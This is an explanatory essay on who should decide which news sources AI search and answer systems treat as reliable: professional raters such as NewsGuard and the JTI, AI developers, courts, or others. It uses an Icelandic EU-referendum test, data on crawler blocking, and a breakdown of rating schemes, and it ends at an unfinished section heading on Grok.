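# Who should decide which sources an AI system treats as trustworthy

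## How an AI system comes to rely on one source over another

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answer many questions by searching the web, reading a few pages and writing a reply that links to some of them. A conventional search engine gives users a ranked list and leaves them to judge which results to believe, whereas an AI system does most of that sorting itself, where users can't see it. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* reports that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Whoever sets the rules for how such a system picks its sources therefore influences what many people read, and there is no agreement on who that should be.

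Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. RAG lets a model use news published after its training and gives readers sources to check, but it does not settle which documents the model should fetch. Choices about sources are made at almost every stage, quite a few of them by people who would not describe their work as judging reliability.

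### One question, from query to citation

On 29 August 2026 Icelanders voted against resuming talks on joining the European Union, with 52.8% voting "no", according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026). Gulf News' *Iceland votes to keep EU membership debate on ice* (2026) reports that sovereignty and fishing rights divided the country. Suppose that a few weeks before the vote, a voter had asked an AI system whether Iceland would lose control of its fishing grounds if it joined the EU.

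The University of Iceland's information service Evrópuvefur, which is state-funded but editorially independent, planned to use Google's Gemini models to answer such questions from the public. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested the system before launch in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They asked it each of 287 questions from the referendum debate twice, once with the service's own archive as the only source and once with the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed most of the answers and flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

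The selection of sources starts before anyone types a question. Gemini, like every large language model, learned from a large collection of text, and its developer, Google, decided what went into it. Many developers train partly on Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of public web pages. Publishers increasingly object. Search Engine Journal reports that the marketing firm BuzzStream found that 75% of leading US and British news sites block Common Crawl's crawler. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a demand from American publishers that the archive itself be deleted. During training, a model may learn to favour some kinds of source even though nobody wrote that preference down as a rule.

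Next, the model turns the voter's question into search queries. In Evrópuvefur's web mode, it had full control over the queries. An English query about the EU's Common Fisheries Policy will tend to bring up Brussels institutions and the foreign press, while an Icelandic one will tend to bring up local papers and blogs, so the wording already affects which evidence the model finds. That wording follows from how the developer trained the model, not from an editor's decision.

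The query then goes to an index, the store of pages that a search engine has collected. A page missing from the index cannot appear in the answer. The search company decides what to collect, publishers decide whether to allow it, and a licensing deal can add articles through a private feed. An institution can also replace the web with its own index. Evrópuvefur's archive mode searched about 670 articles written by experts between 2011 and 2013 and not updated since. Reviewers flagged a source as out of date in only 6% of the archive answers, but the test allowed them no other complaint about the archive. They judged that an archive answer addressed the question at all in only 48.5% of their assessments, compared with 91.5% for web answers. When an archive answer didn't address the question, the model had usually replied that the archive did not hold enough material.

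The next step is ranking. For the archive, a program converts the question and every article into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and retrieves the articles whose lists are closest to the question's. This measures only topic. An angry blog post about cod quotas can be closer to the voter's question than an EU regulation is, because the voter and the blogger use the same words. Web search engines add other signals, such as the links that point to a page, and the search company sets the ranking formula.

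Many systems then apply reranking, which reorders the retrieved documents before the model reads them. A slower, more careful program compares each of the top few dozen pages with the question. Because the list is now short, this is a convenient stage for the company or institution that runs the answer service to adjust for the source as well. It can also install a domain filter, a software rule that excludes certain sites or allows only certain sites.

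The surviving documents reach the model together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally never sees. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded service, named nearly a hundred preferred domains in its prompt for web search. It took the domains and their classification from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project that a single doctoral student had built. The "reputable news outlets" on the list included Reuters, the Brussels politics site Politico and an Irish fishing paper. The list omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source. It also included the site of the European Movement in Ireland, although the same prompt contained a warning against relying on advocacy groups for facts.

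The list was an instruction, not a filter, and it had little effect in practice. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions both ways, and listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it.

Finally, the model writes the answer, relying on some of the documents and passing over others, and the service displays the citations. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, mostly as untrustworthy. RÚV appeared in none of the 287 web answers, but the same model cited it 50 times in each of the separate runs that tested the list. Those runs took place a few days apart from the main ones and used a different format for recording citations. Either the format or the date caused the difference, and nobody had chosen either with RÚV in mind.

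The large commercial services show a more stable pattern. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 366,000 citations that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced for real users in spring 2025. About 9% led to news outlets. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com, and Perplexity's cited the BBC. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of outlets, pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. All those models have since had successors, so the favourites may have changed, but the size of the gap suggests that the news outlets a reader sees depend heavily on which company made the product.

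### Publishers that keep AI crawlers out

Publishers also influence which sources an AI system can use. In a public file called robots.txt, they can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away from parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary. *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites* (Brewster, Fishman and Glick, 2024), an early count by NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 for reliability, covered the 500 news sites with the most engagement in September 2024. Of the 414 sites that scored 80 or more, 67% had asked at least one of seven AI crawlers to stay away, compared with 9% of the 23 sites in the lowest band. The article concluded that chatbots may have to fall back on poor sources. However, 9% of 23 is only two sites, and NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies, as the article discloses.

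Reputable news sites are still more likely than misinformation sites to disallow AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable sites disallowed at least one, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites disallowed 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one.

The crawlers that gather text for training and those that feed live answers are often separate programs, and publishers treat them differently, so blocking AI crawlers does not necessarily mean that AI answers draw mainly on bad sites. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, read the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers in July 2026. Sixty restricted at least one AI crawler by name. Thirty-nine fully blocked the crawler that OpenAI uses for training, but only 16 fully blocked the one behind ChatGPT's search. The 70 are not a representative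 sample of the industry, but the difference explains how a newspaper can be absent from a model's training data and still be cited in its answers. It also fits with Yang's finding that low-credibility outlets were rare among the news sources cited. The same may not hold for Icelandic, which has far fewer good pages to find.

Some publishers now disallow all bots except those they have approved. Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, began doing this in May 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The Journal's list of exceptions has more than 60 entries, including three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the parent company. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers take this approach.

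Blocking a crawler doesn't always keep a publisher's articles out of an AI system's answers. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked where each came from. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to access. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

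Google has been harder for publishers to block, because a publisher that blocks its main crawler also risks disappearing from ordinary search. All 70 publishers in the FT Strategies sample allowed that crawler at least some access. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator forced Google to let news sites opt out of AI scraping (Chan, 2026, *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping*). The same month, Google began testing a control that keeps pages out of AI Overviews.

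A wider agreement followed on 30 October, when Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. By then, none of them had said it was live, and only Microsoft had given a start date, 1 February 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Google will also use the instruction to exclude sites from Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a newspaper that uses it only to object to training will lose its citations in those answers.

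### Lists, weights and what they grade

An operator has a few basic tools for handling the pages that get through. An allow-list names the only sources a system may use, and a blocklist names sources it may not use. A reliability weight is a number that raises or lowers a document's rank according to its source, without excluding it.

Suppose the search on Iceland's fishing grounds finds five documents, each with a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the system passes the top three to the model. The figures below are invented, and multiplying relevance by weight is only one way to combine them.

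| Document | Relevance | Allow-list | Blocklist | Weight | Relevance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner's blog post | 0.90 | – | – | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Story on a hoax site | 0.85 | – | listed | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| National newspaper report | 0.80 | listed | – | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Report on a new local site, unrated | 0.75 | – | – | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| European Commission page | 0.70 | listed | – | 1.0 | 0.70 |

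With no rule, the model receives the blog post, the hoax and the newspaper report. Under the allow-list, it receives only the newspaper report and the Commission page. The blocklist removes the hoax, so the local site moves up behind the blog post and the newspaper report. With weighting, the model receives the newspaper report, the Commission page and the local site, in that order.

Nobody has reviewed the local site, so the allow-list excludes it and the blocklist admits it. Weighting needs a default value for unrated sites. At 0.7, the site makes the top three; at 0.5, its score would fall to 0.38 and the blog post would take its place. Engineers use "coverage" to mean the share of questions or of cited sites for which a list or rating provides any information. Where coverage is low, the default can matter more than the ratings. The top weight is also open to dispute. The Commission knows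 EU fisheries law better than anyone, but it would also negotiate with Iceland in any talks, and an opponent of membership could fairly ask why the Commission's page should score a perfect 1.0.

These tools usually give everything an outlet publishes the same grade, which can hide differences between its sections. In the Icelandic test, reviewers flagged Vísir eight times. Vísir is a mainstream news portal that 61% of the public consider politically independent. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by an outside contributor, in a section that Vísir keeps separate from its news. A single grade for Vísir would rate either its news too low or its outside contributors too high.

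Claim-level assessment judges each statement on its evidence, whoever published it. One of the student reviewers came close to this approach, flagging a page where an answer used it for facts but calling the same page very appropriate where the answer used it to show what people were saying. Judging claims takes more work than rating outlets, because an outlet's rating is made once, in advance, and anyone can look it up, while claims have to be judged afresh for each answer. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that a second model could vet each cited page while the answer is being written, but they concede that this would add another pass, and its cost, to every query.

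### The candidates

There are six main proposals for who should make these choices. Professional raters such as NewsGuard would grade outlets against published criteria and supply the grades to AI companies. AI developers would set the rules for their own products. Governments would decide which sources are trustworthy, or at least set the rules that others must follow. An open community such as Wikipedia's editors, or the general public through surveys and votes, would judge outlets collectively. Individual users, and the ministries, schools and newspapers that offer people an AI system, would each choose their own sources. Under the last proposal, nobody would rate outlets, and the system would weigh the evidence for each claim.

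## The view that professional raters should decide

Judging an outlet properly takes time because someone has to find out who owns it, read a fair sample of what it publishes, check doubtful stories against other evidence, look for corrections and ask the editor to explain. A reader who wants one answer will not do all this, and a search algorithm that counts links is not able to. Supporters of professional rating conclude that trained people should do the work once, publish their reasons and let everyone else use the result, including the companies that build AI systems.

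Steven Brill, who founded The American Lawyer magazine and Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, started NewsGuard in 2018 on that principle. NewsGuard has hired about 50 journalists as analysts and rates more than 35,000 news sources, which by its count supply about 95% of the news that people in nine countries read and share online. The company argues that platforms had tried three bad responses to false stories: removing them, which brought accusations of censorship; attaching fact-checks, which often came after a story had spread; and doing nothing. A rating is already in place when the next false story appears, and the story stays up for anyone who wants to read it.

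Readers keep that choice when the rating is a label beside a link, but not when an AI system uses the rating to choose documents for them.

According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, an analyst examines a site against nine criteria and drafts a report, which the company calls a Nutrition Label. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment before publication and adds any reply to the label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every label, which names its writer and editors. A publisher that still objects can submit a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website. NewsGuard calls the criteria apolitical, arguing that there is no liberal or conservative way to post a correction, but conservative politicians and outlets accuse it of marking down right-wing sites.

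So publishers have a right of reply, but they cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. The workload is also heavy. NewsGuard's browser extension carries labels for more than 13,000 sites, and the company aims to review each one at least once a year. With 50 analysts, that means about 260 sites per analyst, or roughly one every working day. If every yearly update went through the full process, the two chief executives would have to read about 50 labels a day. Some updates take longer than a year. NewsGuard revised its label for The New York Times in May 2022 and not again until February 2024.

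The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) makes a different case for professional assessment. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, started it, and 130 experts from the media, regulators, advertising and digital platforms developed its standard in 2019. According to its *FAQ*, the JTI examines how a newsroom works, not whether particular stories are right, because transparent and accountable newsrooms are more likely to produce reliable journalism. An outlet first answers a questionnaire based on 130 criteria, covering matters such as ownership, funding, corrections and editorial independence. It can then hire an outside audit firm to check the answers. If the outlet passes, the firm issues a certificate that lasts two years, with a further check during that period.

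Under this scheme, no central office has to decide what is true, and someone also audits the auditors. The Alliance for Audited Media became the scheme's first American certifier after a national accreditation board approved it, according to its *Journalism Trust Initiative audit*. But a newsroom with excellent procedures can still publish a false story, and the certificate doesn't help an AI system spot it.

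Both schemes have gaps in coverage. Iceland is not one of NewsGuard's nine countries, so a system answering the question about fishing grounds would probably find no NewsGuard rating for most of the local sites it retrieved. The Journalism Trust Initiative is open to outlets from anywhere but covers only those that apply. It counts more than 2,600 participating outlets in 135 countries, and an outlet can take part by assessing itself, without paying for an audit.

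### Six schemes, several different measurements

Four other schemes often appear alongside these two. Media Bias/Fact Check, which Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, grades outlets on political leaning and factual reporting. Ad Fontes Media, started by the lawyer Vanessa Otero, publishes a chart with leaning on one axis and reliability on the other. AllSides grades only political leaning. The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, estimates the risk that a site will carry disinformation, mainly so that advertisers can avoid high-risk sites.

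| Scheme | What it rates | Criteria | Who rates | Who pays | How an outlet can appeal | Use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Reliability of whole outlets, 0–100 | Nine pass-or-fail tests of credibility and transparency | Staff journalists and editors | Subscribers and licensees, including platforms, advertisers and AI companies | Comment before publication; published complaint; no outside appeal | Yes; Microsoft is the best-known customer, now lapsed |
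| Media Bias/Fact Check | Leaning and factual reporting of whole outlets | Economic and social positions, balance, failed fact-checks, sourcing, transparency | The founder and a small team | Advertising, donations, memberships and data licences | Write to the site with evidence | Not publicly confirmed; researchers use it widely |
| Ad Fontes Media | Individual articles and programmes, averaged for each outlet | Reliability (accuracy, analysis or opinion, headline) and leaning | Panels with left-, centre- and right-leaning analysts | Subscribers, investors and licensees such as advertisers and schools | Ask the company for a new review | Not publicly confirmed |
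| AllSides | Political leaning only, not accuracy | Editorial review and surveys in which readers judge unbranded articles | Mixed panels of staff, plus members of the public | Members, donors, investors, advertising and licences | Ask for a review; anyone can register disagreement online | Not publicly confirmed; news aggregators use it |
| Global Disinformation Index | Disinformation risk of whole sites | Sample articles, plus policies on ownership, funding and corrections | Staff and local researchers | Foundations, governments in the past, advertising technology firms | Ask for a review, but its exclusion list is confidential | Not publicly confirmed; built for advertising |
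| Journalism Trust Initiative | Newsroom procedures | 130 criteria on transparency, independence and ethics | The outlet itself, then an outside auditor | The outlet, sometimes with a subsidy | Through the auditor, whose accreditation standard requires an appeals process | Microsoft's Bing, according to the JTI |

These differences matter because a developer who weights sources by reliability needs ratings that measure it. AllSides could help a system pick sources from both left and right, but it cannot distinguish a careful left-wing newspaper from a careless one. The Global Disinformation Index in effect gives advertisers a blocklist, and because the list is confidential, an outlet may not find out that it is listed. Ad Fontes comes closest to judging individual pieces of journalism, but its published grade for an outlet is an average.

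A developer could combine several schemes, but somebody has to decide how to convert one scale into another. For its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback put a number of source lists on a common scale from 0 to 1. It gave every site on one list of 158 domains a 0. The French weekly Courrier International's list of the papers it translates had no ratings, so an analyst turned the magazine's descriptions of its sources into numbers. Both choices may be reasonable, but a developer who receives only the final score is relying on them.

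### Who pays the raters

Every rater needs money, and those who supply it usually have some interest in the result. NewsGuard's ethics policy forbids it to take money from the publishers it rates. NewsGuard also says that it receives no US government funding and has signed no contract with the US government since 2021; before that, government agencies licensed its data on foreign disinformation. That leaves its customers as the source of money. GB News, a right-leaning British broadcaster, complained to the trade magazine Press Gazette about "commercial outfits seeking to profit from self-created criteria". Maher (2024), in *Newsguard downgrades credibility scores for New York Times*, reported the complaint and added that nobody outside NewsGuard knew how many customers it had or who they were. Maher disclosed having worked at NewsGuard until 2021.

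Customers who rely on the ratings give NewsGuard a reason to be accurate, but in AI the company also tests the products of the firms it hopes to sell to. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when prompted on controversial news topics. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* page puts the rate of false or inaccurate answers at over 40% for AI products without good sourcing and safeguards, and offers the company's data as the remedy. The tests use prompts about known falsehoods, so neither figure measures how often a chatbot goes wrong in ordinary use.

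Under the JTI, by contrast, outlets pay their own auditors, much as companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and can choose a different firm when the certificate expires. A strict auditor could therefore lose business to a lenient one, which is why accreditation matters so much to the scheme. The JTI also has some connection to the platforms. Microsoft offered publishers subsidised access to it in *Supporting journalists and newsrooms*, a page that also promoted NewsGuard's ratings.

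### Working out a NewsGuard score

An outlet gets either all of a criterion's points or none. The table below applies the company's weights to The New York Times after its February 2024 downgrade, to the British site Joe.co.uk with the score Maher reported that April, and to an imaginary outlet that fails only the two criteria worth the most points.

| Criterion | Points | New York Times | Joe.co.uk | Imaginary outlet |
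|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
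| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names its content creators | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **87.5** | **55** | **60** |

The Times lost its perfect score on a single criterion. NewsGuard's *nytimes.com* (2024) concluded that the paper often presented unlabelled opinion as news. One example was a news story that described Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, as "frequently and unapologetically contorting the truth for political gain". NewsGuard also objected to headings such as "Political Memo", which it thought an average reader would not recognise as marking a more opinionated article. A Times spokesperson replied that its news report combined first-hand accounts with context and expertise, but did not address the examples.

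Publishing the criteria lets outsiders follow this reasoning, but the analysts still have to decide how often is too often and where reporting turns into opinion. Maher quotes a passage NewsGuard disliked, which says that Donald Trump had called for suspending the Constitution and vowed to turn opponents into legal targets. The passage is pointed, but it mostly lists things Trump had said, and two experienced editors could easily disagree about whether it belonged in a news story.

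The imaginary outlet in the last column keeps 60 points, although NewsGuard has found that it publishes falsehoods at a significant level and handles information irresponsibly. That score falls in the "Credible with Exceptions" band, from 60 to 74. An outlet could plausibly fail both criteria, because NewsGuard lists failing the first as a reason to fail the second. Many such outlets would also leave serious errors uncorrected and lose another 12.5 points, which would bring them down to 47.5. But 60 is possible, and it is higher than the 55 that Joe.co.uk received despite passing both of the heaviest tests. Joe lost its points for mixing news with opinion, rarely publishing corrections, not identifying its owners and editors, and not labeling advertising clearly.

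A score of 60 was also the line between a green icon and a red one until NewsGuard began to display the score itself, according to its *Note to Users*. An AI company that admitted every source with a score of 60 or more would admit the imaginary outlet and reject Joe. It could avoid this by using the results for each criterion, but then the company, not the rater, would decide which criteria mattered.

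As with Vísir, a single grade hides differences within the paper. The Times's 87.5 covers its science reporting, foreign coverage and sports site as well as the campaign stories that lost it the points. The Daily Mirror, The Daily Beast and HuffPost had the same score in 2024 for failing the same criterion, although the four newsrooms have little else in common. A ranking formula that uses only the score will mark down a Times report about volcanoes because of the campaign stories. A person could read the label, which runs to several thousand words for the Times, and decide that the fault has no bearing on that report. NewsGuard concedes that pass-or-fail marking can make scores less precise, but says partial points would not be feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites.

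### When a rater gets it wrong

NewsGuard's best-known mistake concerned MailOnline, the website of Britain's Daily Mail. In January 2019, Microsoft built NewsGuard into the mobile version of its Edge browser. The Week's *Daily Mail hits out over ‘fake news’ rating by Microsoft app* reports that the add-on warned visitors to MailOnline that the site "generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy and accountability". Shortly after the Mail protested, NewsGuard admitted it had been wrong on some counts and gave the site a low passing grade.

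In 2024 MailOnline still had only 64.5 points out of 100, and NewsGuard held that it had promoted false claims about migrants, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Yet the site must have kept the 22 points for the heaviest criterion, since no combination of failures that includes it adds up to the 35.5 points lost. NewsGuard had evidently judged that the false claims were not serious enough for the site to fail that criterion. If it had judged them slightly more serious, MailOnline would have lost those 22 points and fallen to 42.5, well into the unreliable range.

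Supporters of professional raters can reasonably say that the procedure worked, because the publisher objected and the rater reviewed its decision and publicly changed it. Far fewer people could have challenged an unexplained change in a search formula. But the right of reply is useful only if the outlet responds seriously. GB News refuses as a rule to answer NewsGuard's queries. When NewsGuard asked the Daily Star about its stories that Vladimir Putin had died, an editor asked in reply how NewsGuard knew that he hadn't.

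The Mail could also see the warning on its own pages. If an AI system quietly ranks a newspaper lower, the newspaper may notice only that it has fewer visitors. A mistaken rating is also harder to correct. A company can load a revised rating into a live ranking system within minutes, but if it has used the old rating to train a model, the effect may remain until it retrains the model.

### How ratings reach AI systems

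NewsGuard began selling data to AI developers in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. The licence that NewsGuard (2023) announced includes source ratings, which developers can use as a signal in training or show beside the citations in an answer. It also includes a catalogue of false claims in circulation, with evidence against each one and wording that software can use to recognise it. People compile the catalogue in advance, but it assesses individual claims, so it can catch a falsehood in an otherwise reliable newspaper.

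To show the need for the product, NewsGuard cited a test in which it had prompted ChatGPT with 100 false narratives from the catalogue and received false or misleading text for 80 of them. ChatGPT could not yet search the web, so it had no retrieved pages that source ratings could have helped it sort. The result therefore supports the need for the catalogue of claims more than the need for source ratings.

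Microsoft was NewsGuard's most prominent customer. *How Microsoft Uses NewsGuard to Support its Trusted, Transparent Technology* (McCoole, 2023) lists the Edge browser, the MSN news service, Bing search, the chatbot Bing Chat and a search tool for schools among the products that used NewsGuard's data. According to NewsGuard, Bing Chat's responses often included "fine tuning" from the ratings and guardrails from the catalogue. Crovitz argued that AI companies had a stronger reason to buy such data than social media companies did, because they need to sell to corporations and governments that want accurate answers. A NewsGuard contributor made the same argument at Nieman Lab, citing Microsoft's licence for Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat. None of these sources shows how much a rating changed a given answer.

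The arrangement appears to have ended. In December 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote to Microsoft to challenge its support for NewsGuard's media literacy programme. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Investigation Leads Microsoft to Disavow Support* later praised the company for distancing itself from the programme. Microsoft's material for schools still mentioned NewsGuard until late 2025, when The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* quoted a Microsoft spokesman as saying that the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". NewsGuard rates The Daily Wire as unreliable, but the article quotes Microsoft directly. The spokesman said the decision was part of a regular review of partnerships and did not say when the contract had ended.

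By then the Federal Trade Commission was investigating NewsGuard too, though it withdrew its demand for documents in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports. Whatever Microsoft's reasons were, a rater that depends on licence fees can keep full control of its ratings and still lose its influence on AI answers when one large customer leaves.

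Bing still uses some outside assessments. In a March 2026 report under the EU's code on disinformation, Microsoft says "trustworthiness indicators from trusted fact checkers and research organizations" help set a website's authority score, and that the same mechanisms apply to Bing's generative AI features. It does not name the organisations there. The JTI may be one of them: *The Journalism Trust Initiative is rewarding transparent and trustworthy news* (2024) reports that Microsoft had implemented the standard in Bing. Other platforms have been slower, to judge by the Journalism Trust Initiative's *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants*, a joint appeal to build the certificate into search and recommendation algorithms. NewsGuard still lists AI companies among its licensees, without naming them. Users of an AI system therefore can't easily find out whether a professional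 rater influenced an answer.

NewsGuard has since found two ways to reach users without a developer's help. In May 2026 it extended its browser add-on, which costs $4.95 a month, to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. When either chatbot cites a website, a subscriber sees the site's score next to the link. In the company's example, ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the add-on displayed a score of 15 out of 100. There is a case for such help, since only 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. But the score appears after the model has chosen its sources and written its answer, so it can make a reader doubt the sentence that relies on TASS without improving the answer itself.

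The company's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, does control what the model reads. It draws on more than 12,000 sites and, according to NewsGuard, excludes a source if it promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign adversary, or scores below 60. The rule on false claims would exclude the imaginary outlet with exactly 60 points, so NewsGuard evidently does not consider the score a sufficient test. The rule on foreign adversaries is not one of the nine journalistic criteria, and it requires someone to decide which countries are hostile.

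NewsGuard AI also splits its revenue with the publishers it cites. This gives news organisations a reason to let it use their work, at a time when many block AI crawlers. It also gives the rater a financial relationship with the outlets it rates, even though the money flows from NewsGuard to the publisher. A publisher's score now affects whether it can be paid, as well as its reputation and perhaps its advertising. With its 2024 score of 55, Joe.co.uk would receive neither citations nor a share of the revenue.

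## The view that AI developers should decide

Supporters of developer control argue that AI companies should choose the sources because they already have to make related decisions. A company that licenses a rater's scores still decides how much they count, which pages its model reads and when an answer is too weak to show. The company can also follow a question through to the citation, while a rater examines outlets and rarely sees the answers that draw on them. Customers blame the company when an answer is wrong.

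Most errors occur in retrieval, the part of the process that developers control. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on fresh news and traced 71.5% of 1,497 errors to this step. The chatbot had found either nothing useful or a page on the same subject with different details.

Developers can also act quickly. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia to chatbots and search engines for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR then sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, and Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. An outside rater could hardly have worked faster, although such a fix may reach only the queries that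 a journalist happened to send.

Competition is supposed to keep developers from choosing bad sources. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI says it gives businesses that build on its models wide latitude because those that restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI itself if users left when the sources were bad. But Yang, who also looked at which of two AI search answers people preferred, found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news outlets significantly affected people's satisfaction. A developer could therefore cite worse newspapers without losing many customers.

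### Editorial freedom and Moody v. NetChoice

In the United States, developers may also have a constitutional right to decide which sources their systems treat as trustworthy. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously sent the cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined the full range of activities the laws covered.

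Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion gave the lower courts guidance for further proceedings, and that guidance matters for AI. Kagan compared a platform's feed to a newspaper's opinion page. She reasoned that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's speech by its own standards. The First Amendment protects those choices, and a state may not override them to achieve a better balance of views. On this reasoning, a state could not order an AI company to cite more or fewer conservative newspapers.

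It is unsettled whether the reasoning extends to AI answers. Kagan was writing about products such as Facebook's News Feed, for which the company had written content rules. She expressly left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, asked separately whether a person has made an expressive choice at all if a platform's owners hand the decisions to an AI tool. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, regarded the majority's remarks about feeds as non-binding. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to treat the output of chatbots made by Character.AI as protected speech.

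A source policy that people at the company wrote down looks much like an editor's decision, far more so than a preference that the model picked up in training and that nobody at the company intended or knows about. An AI system also writes new sentences instead of arranging other people's posts. That could strengthen a developer's claim to be speaking for itself, but the developer would then find it harder to avoid liability for what the sentences say. The First Amendment limits only American government bodies, so it gives a developer no protection from British or European regulators. Whether the US government may require neutrality in the AI systems it buys is a separate question.

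### What developers say about their sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where people disagree, the model should present the best argument for each significant view and give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. For the Icelandic voter, that would mean an accurate account of EU fisheries law, followed by the best case from each campaign. The passage does not explain what makes a source reliable, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

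These are defaults that users, and businesses that build on the model, can change. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI rules out third-party customisation that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions by introducing biases or omissions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle questions with false premises. The sentence about reliable sources was still in the latest version when OpenAI quoted it to NPR.

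Google publishes far more detailed guidance in its Search Quality Rater Guidelines, which run to well over a hundred pages and tell contractors how to judge a sample of search results. Raters look for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and, above all, trust, and they apply stricter standards to subjects such as health and money. Google uses their scores to test whether a change to its ranking formula improves the results, and says that no rater's score directly changes a page's ranking. Publishers can read the criteria but can't look up their own scores, as they can with NewsGuard's. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google adds a condition for AI Overviews, which it shows only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses".

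Microsoft told NPR that its AI services base their responses on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Anthropic told NPR that it designed Claude to provide accurate and balanced information and to point out when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint.

Anthropic also instructs Claude on a subject in which the company has a stake. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks such texts on his blog, quotes a passage from the August 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about the US export controls that had led to the suspension of some Anthropic models. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to give a fair account without personal opinions, look for newer information, and refer users to Anthropic's own statement for anything further. There is a good reason for this, since a model trained before the events would otherwise get them wrong, but it also means that one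 party to a dispute with the government is directing readers to its own account. A newspaper reporting on its owner has the same problem, although its readers can at least see who the owner is.

None of these policies lists the outlets it favours or the weight each one gets. An outsider can compare an answer with the stated principle but can't tell why the answer included one newspaper and not another.

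### Grok and Grokipedia

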